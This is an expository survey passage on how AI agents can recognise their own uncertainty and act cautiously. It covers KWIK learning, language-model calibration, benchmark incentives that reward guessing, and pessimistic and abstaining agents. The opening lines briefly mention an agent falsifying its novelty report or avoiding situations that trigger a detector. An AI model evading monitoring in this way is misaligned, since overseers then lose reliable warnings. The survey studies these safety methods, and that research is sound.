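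Designers could rely less on the agent's honesty by running a detector outside it, for example on the raw camera images. The agent would then have no report to falsify, although it might still avoid situations that trigger the alarm. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, however, Deep SVDD worked worse on raw images than on the agent's internal features, and barely better than the rules based on action probabilities.

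## Knowing what one does not know

Novelty detectors measure how unusual a situation is. A learner can also check whether its past observations determine the answer to a question, and output "I don't know" if they do not. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this idea into an exact standard for learning algorithms, called KWIK learning after the initials of the title.

### A learner that may not guess

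The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses. Each is a function that gives an output for every possible input, and one of them, h*, is the truth. The learner also receives two numbers, a permitted error ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The following steps then repeat:

1. The environment presents an input x, which may be as awkward as an adversary can make it.
2. The learner gives an answer ŷ or says "I don't know", written ⊥.
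3. An answer must satisfy |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε. A single answer outside this margin makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner said ⊥, it observes the true output, possibly with some noise.

The chance of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner outputs ⊥ must also not exceed a fixed bound B(ε, δ), because otherwise it could succeed by never answering. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee holds even when deployment differs from training.

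Suppose the coffee robot has to predict whether its owner will mind if it moves an object. It has four hypotheses, and the owner always answers truthfully, so there is no noise.

| Hypothesis: the owner minds about | Metal tin | China bowl | Glass vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| Glass only | No | No | Yes |
| Glass and china | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

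The robot keeps every hypothesis that fits the owner's answers so far. If they all make the same prediction about an object, the robot gives that prediction. Otherwise, it says "I don't know" and asks the owner. Suppose the owner doesn't mind about any of the objects, and the tin comes first. One hypothesis differs from the other three, so the robot asks, and the owner's "no" eliminates "everything". The bowl then eliminates "glass and china", and the vase eliminates "glass only". After saying "I don't know" three times, the robot has one hypothesis left and never needs to ask again.

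The robot never needs more than three questions. When hypotheses disagree, at least one is wrong, so each answer eliminates at least one, and the robot asks at most |H| − 1 questions. A luckier order takes fewer. If the vase had come first, the owner's "no" would have eliminated three hypotheses at once. The robot can also make some correct predictions before it has finished learning. After asking about one metal tin, it can predict the owner's answer for every other metal tin.

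Noise makes learning slower. Suppose the robot wants to know how often its owner takes milk, and the owner decides at random each morning. To estimate the probability to within ε, the learner has to say ⊥ about

(1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

times. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 185 mornings. The robot may then answer "about 50%", and this counts as knowing, because only ignorance calls for ⊥, not chance.

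A learner that never guesses may have to say ⊥ ("I don't know") very often. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a rule that holds only when certain conditions, out of n possible ones, are all met. A learner that can guess "no" when unsure will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to say ⊥ a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2), which is on the order of a million for 40 conditions. Theorists have since studied compromises in which a learner may make a few mistakes in exchange for saying ⊥ less often.

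The original purpose of KWIK learning was exploration. In one example, an agent has to find the cheapest of three routes through a network. An agent that fits a plausible set of costs to its first trip keeps taking the middle route, at a cost of 13, because it estimates that the top route costs 14, when it really costs 12. A KWIK learner recognises that its observations don't determine the cost of part of the top route, provisionally assumes that this part is free, and tries the route. An agent that explored vases in the same way would break them to see what happens. The KWIK standard specifies when a learner should say "I don't know", but not what an agent should do next.

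### When the truth is not on the list

The guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in H. Suppose the owner cares only about the china, which was inherited, so none of the four hypotheses fits. The robot asks about the tin, hears "no" and eliminates "everything". It asks about the vase, hears "no" and eliminates both hypotheses that mention glass. Only "nothing" remains, so when the robot reaches the inherited bowl, it predicts with certainty that the owner will not mind.

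The robot has answered "I don't know" twice, which is within its limit of three. Li, Littman and Walsh require this limit to hold even when the truth lies outside H, but they note that the answers need not be accurate in that case.

More questions of the same kind would not reveal the gap. The algorithm can detect that the truth is missing if every hypothesis has been eliminated. This never happens with yes-or-no outputs, because the robot asks only when its hypotheses disagree, and then at least one of them fits whatever the owner says. The robot could learn from a complaint about the bowl, but the bowl may already be broken by then.

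Li, Littman and Walsh left open the case where the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had taken up KWIK learning for AI alignment, returned to this problem in a 2016 talk. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, which is based on that talk, points out that a learner's hypotheses will not include the real universe, because they have to fit inside the learner. It also notes that KWIK learning works only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

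The talk proposes a different starting point. Let Q be the learner's prior over possible rules f, and let P be the unknown "true" prior, which describes how likely each rule really is. The learner does not need Q to equal P. It needs what the talk calls a grain of truth, meaning that for some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every rule f.

With k = 100, a rule that has a true probability of 50% needs a prior of at least 0.5%. The condition limits how badly the learner can underestimate a danger. If L(f) is the harm that some policy would do if f were the true rule, and harm is never negative, then

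E_P[L] = Σ P(f) L(f) ≤ k Σ Q(f) L(f) = k E_Q[L].

If the learner calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the true chance is at most one in ten thousand. A designer who trusted the value of k could therefore allow for a poor prior by requiring a safety margin of k.

This is weaker than assuming that the prior is right, but it still requires realizability. The robot with four hypotheses gives "china only" a probability of zero, and no value of k can make up for that. Its designers would have to include many more hypotheses, and with 10,000 of them the simple algorithm may have to ask 9,999 questions. They would also have to choose k without knowing P. MIRI described the research as unfinished. Its initial results suggested that a learner could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some cases.

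### What a language model's probabilities mean

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), though it has no explicit list of hypotheses to rule out. If a question has four options labelled A to D, the probabilities of those letters could show how sure the model is.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues, studied a single family of models. It found that base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that larger ones were better calibrated. More recently, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were also well calibrated on open-ended questions when calibration was measured by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Its theory predicts this result wherever a model can easily estimate, before it starts writing,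 how its answers would be distributed over the possible meanings.

Most people use chat models, which are language models trained further to hold conversations. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 15 chat models on 21,407 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, with two phrasings of each prompt. They recorded the probability each model gave to the answer letter it chose. Most were overconfident, giving their answers probabilities above 95% even where they were right only 60% of the time.

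More accurate models were no better calibrated. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two Llama 3.1 models had much smaller calibration errors than their Llama 3.0 predecessors but similar accuracy. This suggests that calibration depends on details of the training that have little to do with ability.

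The top probability was still useful for ranking answers, and its AUC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.81). Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain whenever the top probability fell below a threshold, set for each model using only 20 questions with known answers. The last two columns below show points per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer.

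| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Points, always answering | Points, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | 0.525 | −111.8 | −5.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1 | 0.693 | −25.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5 | 0.756 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 0.602 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 0.833 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 0.842 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral were about equally accurate, but abstention helped GPT-3.5 Turbo far more because its probabilities were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Falcon's improvement is less impressive than it looks, since always abstaining would have scored 0. GPT-4o gained little because it already made few mistakes.

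Training can spoil a model's calibration without changing how its answers rank by confidence, for example by stretching its raw scores. If two questions have two options each, and the options' raw scores differ by 4 on the first question and by 2 on the second, the top probabilities are 98% and 88%. Dividing all the scores by 4, an adjustment known as temperature scaling, lowers these probabilities to 73% and 62% but keeps their order. Kadavath and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment could repair the calibration of a model trained on human feedback.

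Plaut and colleagues point out that a model's top probability may be low because several options are right or because it can't find a good one. The model has reason to ask for help only in the second case.

### Why models guess

A model could have good information about its own uncertainty and still never say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable and that developers then test models in ways that reward guessing.

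Kalai and colleagues first consider facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 plausible wrong ones. They prove that if a model is well calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber true ones, its rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling true statements from false ones. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Good calibration does not prevent these errors. A base model could avoid them by always saying "I don't know", but it would then do poorly at imitating text, which is what it is trained to do.

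Later training could teach the model to admit when it is unsure, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same facts, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses would score higher on nearly every leaderboard. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

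They propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions of every test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Because the target is in the prompt, one model can do well at every setting by becoming more reluctant as the target rises. Testers can check this from its answers alone, without asking for a confidence rating.

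Kalai and colleagues want these targets in the main benchmarks, including programming tests, because they think a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of points lost elsewhere. They argue from incentives and do not test how much a change of scoring would alter a model. They also do not account for how serious each error is. A model would lose the same number of points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong dose of medicine, although a doctor would want very different targets for the two.

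Developers can also put the incentive directly into training. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and others on training language models to reason about their uncertainty. A standard tool for rewarding honest confidence is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a stated confidence q and the outcome c, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

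E[(q − c)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the model's average loss is lowest when q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

A model rewarded only for calibration could score well by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for each right answer closes this loophole. The expected reward becomes p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. The model therefore gains both from being right more often and from stating its confidence honestly.

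All these schemes reward a model for using its estimate of p, but they can't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. If a model assigns a probability near 1 to a wrong answer, it will give that answer even when the target is 90%.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it has every incentive to estimate p correctly. They tested ten fairly small open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, on three multiple-choice datasets covering academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Two of these came in both 4-option and 10-option versions, making five datasets in all.

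For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option and called this its accuracy. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that number from the question and options before answering. The penalty grew with the squared error, so the best strategy was to predict the true value. They held back whole topics for testing. In medicine, for instance, the models trained on subjects such as surgery and anatomy and were tested on eye medicine, physiology and skin diseases.

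Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a percentage, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from inside the network. Even so, the trained models' predictions were clearly informative.

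Yax and colleagues then compared them with a second quantity, output consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answer probabilities to the largest entropy possible for that number of options. It is 1 if the model would always give the same answer and 0 if it would choose at random. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the most probable option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

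On the medical test, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

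The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, which was much closer to its training data of easy sums and multiplication by larger numbers. To check whether this closeness explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. In the table, a positive number means that predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative number means the reverse.

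| Training data | Test data | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models that judged their arithmetic accurately relied on consistency instead when the subject changed. Across 38,581 individual test questions, predictions also shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the distance from the training questions grew (a correlation of 0.49).

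Models learned to track consistency early in training and learned their accuracy on particular training questions later. When the researchers read the predictions from the middle of the network instead of the end, the models still tracked consistency but largely lost their advantage in tracking accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore not just a copy of the answer probabilities that the network computes in its last step.

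Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a first-person view, because the model draws on the state of its own beliefs. Tracking accuracy is more like a third-person view, such as a teacher's view of a pupil. A teacher who has marked a lot of a pupil's arithmetic can predict the pupil's next arithmetic result, including the mistakes the pupil makes with confidence, but has little idea from that work how the pupil will do in biology.

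In a novel situation, the agent has no such record, so it has to rely on consistency. Consistency is useful when an agent wavers between answers, but it gives no warning when the agent is firmly wrong. The kitchen robot was firmly wrong after it eliminated every hypothesis but "nothing", and so were the CoinRun agents that had all learned to run to the right.

The finding may also explain why Plaut and colleagues got better rankings from more accurate models. A model that is usually right makes few firm mistakes, so its consistency is a good guide to its accuracy. On a subject where the same model is often wrong, this guide may be less reliable even though it is needed most. Plaut and colleagues compared models on standard benchmarks, so the higher AUC of more accurate models there does not rule this out.

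All ten models were small and answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. A larger model, or one that can check its answer step by step, might detect some errors that these models could not. Yax and colleagues also used only one method to measure the distance between questions. But the experiment shows that the right incentive is not enough to prevent overconfidence, since the models had nothing to gain from it and still predicted success on questions that they reliably got wrong.

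### Stated confidence in newer models

Users of many systems cannot see token probabilities and have to ask the model how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how reliable these confidence reports are. The models included GPT-4o, which Plaut also tested, and several newer ones, such as Google's Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini Flash 3.

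Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know". It had no information about this choice when it gave its rating, so the rating could not have been an attempt to justify the choice.

In the four models that did not reason before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.68. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted abstention considerably better than correctness. When models rated their confidence on a scale of verbal labels, the AUC was higher for abstention than for correctness by a median of 0.13, compared with only 0.02 for token probabilities.

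Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were an honest but noisy estimate of being right. For example, if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, its confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder was almost useless for predicting correctness but still predicted abstention. Stated confidence seems to reflect both the evidence for an answer and something like a readiness to stand by it.

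Four reasoning models showed the same gap on benchmarks that included very hard questions with free-form answers. Kumaran also found a direction in Gemma 4's internal activity that was specific to stated confidence. Increasing or decreasing activity along this direction changed how the model later chose between committing to an answer and abstaining.

The four non-reasoning models abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset. They always abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. An abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a model can decline most questions and still be poor at identifying the ones it would get wrong.

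The functional definition of awareness requires a state to track reliability and be able to guide behaviour. In these models, stated confidence was strongly connected to behaviour but only weakly to reliability. Designers who can read token probabilities would do better to base abstention rules on those than on stated confidence, at least for short answers. Stronger models released since Kumaran's tests in June 2026 may do better. Question-answering tests also give only indirect evidence about tool-using agents, whose decisions can each involve many steps.

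### Does consistency count as self-knowledge?

Yax and colleagues suggest that self-knowledge may not be able to go much beyond tracking consistency. A model has direct access only to its beliefs, not to the truth. If it learned a falsehood from its training text, it may hold that belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal difference between the two. The researchers cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see also follows their own consistency more closely than their accuracy. Rejecting consistency as self-knowledge in machines would therefore mean rejecting much of human confidence too.

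They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of memory cannot hold all its knowledge together with a complete description of the limits of that knowledge, because the description would also have to cover itself. This does not rule out a rough description, such as "often wrong about eye diseases", which takes up very little space and would have helped the models on the medical test.

Under the much stricter KWIK standard, a learner that gives a firm wrong answer fails, however consistent it is. By that standard, the models that reliably chose wrong options did not know their limits, since they would have answered where they should have said "I don't know". They tracked how settled their answers were. This is a form of self-knowledge, but it reveals a model's limits only in subjects where its settled answers are usually correct, and a model can't identify those subjects by examining its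 own answers.

Yax and colleagues speculate that the best achievable system would combine both signals, using consistency everywhere and a record of past results where one exists. How a model would choose between them is an open question, but their results suggest that distance from familiar data plays a part. For example, a British visitor crossing a road in Paris may look right first out of habit. She can do this consistently and be aware of how sure she feels, but she will still look the wrong way unless she remembers that she is in France.

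## Caution as a rule for choosing: abstaining and planning for the worst case

Once an agent has estimated how reliable its judgement is, it needs a rule for turning that estimate into an action. A cautious rule limits the harm the agent will do if its judgement is wrong, even if that means giving up some expected reward. When the coffee robot stops in front of the vase, it delays the coffee but avoids breaking a vase that it may have wrongly judged to be junk.

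Economists study two attitudes that resemble caution. Risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes, even when the odds are known. A risk-averse person may take a guaranteed £45 over a coin flip for £100. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player picks an urn, guesses a colour, and wins if she then draws a ball of that colour. If she knows nothing about the mixture, her chance is 50% with either urn, but an ambiguity-averse player prefers the urn whose contents she knows.

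Either attitude can make an agent cautious, but neither is necessary. If breaking an heirloom bowl is 100 times as bad as a cup of coffee is good, a robot that maximizes its average reward will not take a 5% risk of breaking the bowl to get the coffee. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Be Cautious* that a dislike of unknown odds produces caution only if the agent's beliefs include the right doubts. A robot that has ruled out the possibility that its owner cares about the bowl will handle it boldly, however much the robot dislikes unknown odds.

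### When doing nothing is dangerous

Caution is also different from inaction. A robot that stops moving in a kitchen usually leaves things as they were, but a car that stops on a motorway is surrounded by fast traffic. When an automated car can no longer drive itself, regulations require it to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which normally ends in a stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the car may still be in danger afterwards. It has reached the least risky state available, but experts do not usually consider a standstill in a motorway lane safe.

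Getting out of that state is risky too. A remote operator could try to move the car to the hard shoulder, but the connection might drop halfway or a faulty car might swerve into the next lane. The move could also confuse other drivers, who expect the car to stay where it is. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may have only unacceptable options. They suggest keeping automated cars off roads where the emergency manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if the cars can drive there well, so that the cautious decision is made before the journey, while there is still a safe alternative.

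In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected incidents in which stopping caused trouble for others. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in one San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, an automated car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance crew. A stationary car is less likely to hit anyone, but designers also have to consider other harms, such as blocking traffic or delaying emergency crews.

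In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) recommend that an uncertain system choose an option that is permissible on any reasonable view, or ask a human. Their definition of conservative behaviour includes inaction only where it is safe.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose that an action brings a gain g if the agent's judgement is right and a loss L if it is wrong, while abstaining brings 0. If p is the probability of being right, the expected result of acting is

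pg − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (g + L).

For example, if g = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 99%. Kalai and colleagues used the same relation in reverse, starting with a confidence target and calculating the penalty for a wrong answer from it.

If abstaining does harm c, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(g + L). A car that would lose 99 by driving on wrongly and 50 by stopping in its lane should drive on if it is more than 49% sure of the road ahead. If stopping is at least as bad as the worst result of driving, the car should drive on no matter how unsure it is.

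High thresholds leave little room for overconfidence. Take a system with g = 1 and L = 99 that reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 95% of the time. Its own estimate puts it above the threshold, with an average gain of 0.5 per action. The true average is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.

Every percentage point of overconfidence lowers the expected payoff by one unit per action, because g + L is 100. Designers could raise the cut-off to compensate, but only if they had measured the overconfidence. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 error-free trials in comparable situations, which are rarely available for a new situation.

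The loss must also be large enough relative to what the agent can gain, because a system with a large enough reward for its task might accept any fixed penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore set the penalty for infringing someone's rights at R/p, where R is the largest reward the system could get from its task. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if p is the highest chance of infringement that the designers will tolerate. A plan with a greater chance of infringement than p then has an expected penalty above R, which no success at the task can outweigh. If the designers tolerate a chance of 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 10,000 times the largest reward.

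These calculations can only include harms that somebody has thought of and put a number on, so they leave out failures nobody has imagined.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that avoids harms its designers never described. It has a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any sequence of actions. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At every step the agent does the following:

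1. It updates the posterior probability of each world-model.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β.
3. For every policy, it computes the expected reward in each of these models and notes the lowest figure, the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
5. Before acting, it draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If this estimate beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

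The policy in step 4 maximizes the minimum of V(π, ν) over the models kept in step 2, where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in world-model ν.

Suppose the agent has three world-models and can choose between a novel action and a familiar one.

| World-model | Posterior | Novel action pays | Familiar action pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

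With β = 0.95, the agent only needs to include models A and B, since their combined probability is 0.98. The novel action yields at least 0.9 in both, so the agent chooses it. With β = 0.99, the agent must also include C, which lowers the novel action's worst result to 0. The agent therefore chooses the familiar action.

An agent that maximized its average reward would value the novel action at 0.972 and take it in either case. It would reject the action only if the payoff in model C were below −18.6, so somebody would have to tell it that C describes a disaster. The pessimistic agent avoids the action without that information, but once a model is in the set, it ignores whether that model's probability is 2% or 90%. The pessimistic agent still averages over chance events within each model, so it is averse to unknown odds but not to risk.

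### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as the destruction of an heirloom. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time during its whole lifetime. If E does happen, the mentor took the action that brought it about. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares this with the prior of a "disaster model", which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

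No evidence can separate these two models before E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same until then. In the same way, a million mornings with clear worktops left both vase hypotheses equally likely. If β is close enough to 1, the disaster model therefore probably stays in the set, and any policy about to cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a higher value, and if every policy is at zero, the mentor decides. The proof does not require anyone to define E or recognise it as bad.

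β may need to be very close to 1. The product c · w is the prior probability of the disaster model. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight. This raises w but leaves c unchanged, because the mentor's uneventful actions fit both models equally well.

The result also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough never to be the first to break an heirloom could also never be the first to cure a disease unless its mentor took the decisive step. The agent can still improve on its mentor's choices, though. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. They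 also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

The guarantee depends heavily on which models are in the set. If the true world-model is missing, w is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. The set also needs the disaster model, because otherwise nothing makes the fatal action look bad. Cohen and Hutter therefore include every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, which works for any event that a program can detect within similar limits. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives always exceed some positive amount, since without that the agent might never stop handing decisions to its mentor. The approach also requires trusting the mentor not to cause the disaster.

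The agent cannot be built with a set of models this large, because nobody can compute the posterior over it. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the set is very simple, and they hope practical approximations will keep some of the agent's properties.

### Learning which actions are cautious

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested a method of this kind that can run on a computer. They replaced the posterior with an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks, each trained to predict rewards from the same data. Their planner repeatedly draws N networks at random, selects the k that predict the worst results for the current policy, and improves the policy using those k. The most pessimistic setting they tried draws 20 networks and uses only the one with the worst prediction, while using all N amounts to averaging.

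In the first task, the agent saw handwritten digits and earned 1 point for choosing the matching label and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action always earned 0.25 points. The researchers thought of it as asking for help, but the agent was given only its number. When they then showed the agent pictures of clothing, a policy based on a single network chose the eleventh action less than 2% of the time. The most pessimistic policy chose it 89% of the time for clothing and 68% for letters, but only 2% for new digits. The letters it labelled were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o and s.

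The networks' predictions all matched for the eleventh action, because its reward had never varied, but differed on which digit a boot might be. The agent could therefore discover a safe option that nobody had pointed out. When the researchers changed the task so that asking for help was penalized unless a signal in the image showed that help was available, the agent almost never asked without the signal and instead chose labels with less at stake.

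The 89% figure comes from planning for each picture separately. When the planner had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, the rate fell to 29%. A network then counted as the worst only if it predicted poor results on average over thousands of pictures, so its prediction for any one boot mattered little.

The method was tested over a sequence of decisions in a driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, policies based on averaging nearly always drove at full speed. More pessimistic policies slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalized from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

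The agent showed no caution when the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits. The networks had not seen enough to learn that the eleventh action was reliable, so a pessimistic agent had no reason to prefer it. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. An agent therefore needs a good deal of ordinary experience before it can identify a safe option.

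The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to and is unsure only about the reward. A coffee robot using it would have to know that reaching across the worktop will topple the vase, and be unsure only about how the owner will react. If the agent is also unsure about the physical consequences, a sound planner apparently has to consider policies that depend on the whole history of events, and typical environments have far too many of these to search.

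### Exploring without a mentor

An agent that always abstains in new situations will never learn which of them it could have handled. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask whether an agent can learn this safely without help. In each of T rounds, their agent meets a situation described by n numbers and either commits to its trained policy or abstains. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what the reward for committing would have been. The origin represents a completely familiar situation, and situations farther from it are less familiar.

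Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. Suppose the reward falls steadily with distance, and very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then an agent that always commits in the first round, as standard learning algorithms do, has an infinite expected loss.

They also prove that caution cannot always succeed. If every situation lies at distance T, the reward for committing might be 1 everywhere or hugely negative everywhere, and only committing would reveal which. One attempt could lose as much reward as a lifetime of good decisions would gain, while never trying could forgo all of that gain.

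Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a ball around the origin with radius ln T and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small boxes.
3. In each box it commits and records the average reward, until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. From then on it abstains in that box.

Inside the ball, the agent commits wherever harm has not been demonstrated. The rewards change gradually with distance, which limits the loss from any one mistake. If they fall by at most 1 per unit of distance and the agent is set to run for a million rounds, the radius is 13.8 and a single mistake loses at most about 14, which the agent can easily make up over the run. A longer planned run permits a wider ball, but the ball doesn't grow during the run, and the area where the agent commits can only shrink as it rules boxes out. Liaw and Plaut leave it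 to future work to extend the ball around boxes that have proved safe.

Leaving out constants, the expected regret compared with the best choice in every round is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T).

The first term is the regret from learning inside the ball. The second, which Liaw and Plaut call the "price of caution", comes from situations outside the ball that the agent could perhaps have handled. For any fixed distribution of situations, both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends towards zero, though this can be very slow. With one dimension and all constants set to 1, the first term alone exceeds a million after a million rounds, so the guarantee is weaker than that of an agent that always abstains. The guarantee becomes informative only after more than ten million rounds, and later still with more dimensions.

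| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Rewards change gradually with distance | A disaster may lie right next to a safe situation, like the X-ray spots just above and below 3 mm |
| Committing pays at the origin | The agent has no safe place to start, and abstaining forever may be best |
| Situations are independent draws from one distribution | They may drift away from the origin, and the bound no longer holds |
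| Abstaining is always safe | The agent does harm by holding back, like a car stopped on a motorway |
| The agent can measure distance correctly | It may commit in situations that only look familiar |

Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. If one of two untried actions brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited loss, and the agent has no way to tell which is which, then without help it can only guess. Having a mentor to ask removes part of this difficulty, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves regret guarantees for agents that have one.

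### Concepts that exclude edge cases

An agent can also create unfamiliar situations itself. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from MIRI, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system that has learned from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must then make screwdrivers. It might produce extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap to make and its classifier accepts them. Such mistakes matter more when a system searches for designs than when it only classifies objects it is given. If the classifier wrongly accepts one design in a million, a search through a billion designs will find about a thousand of these errors, and some may score better than any real screwdriver.

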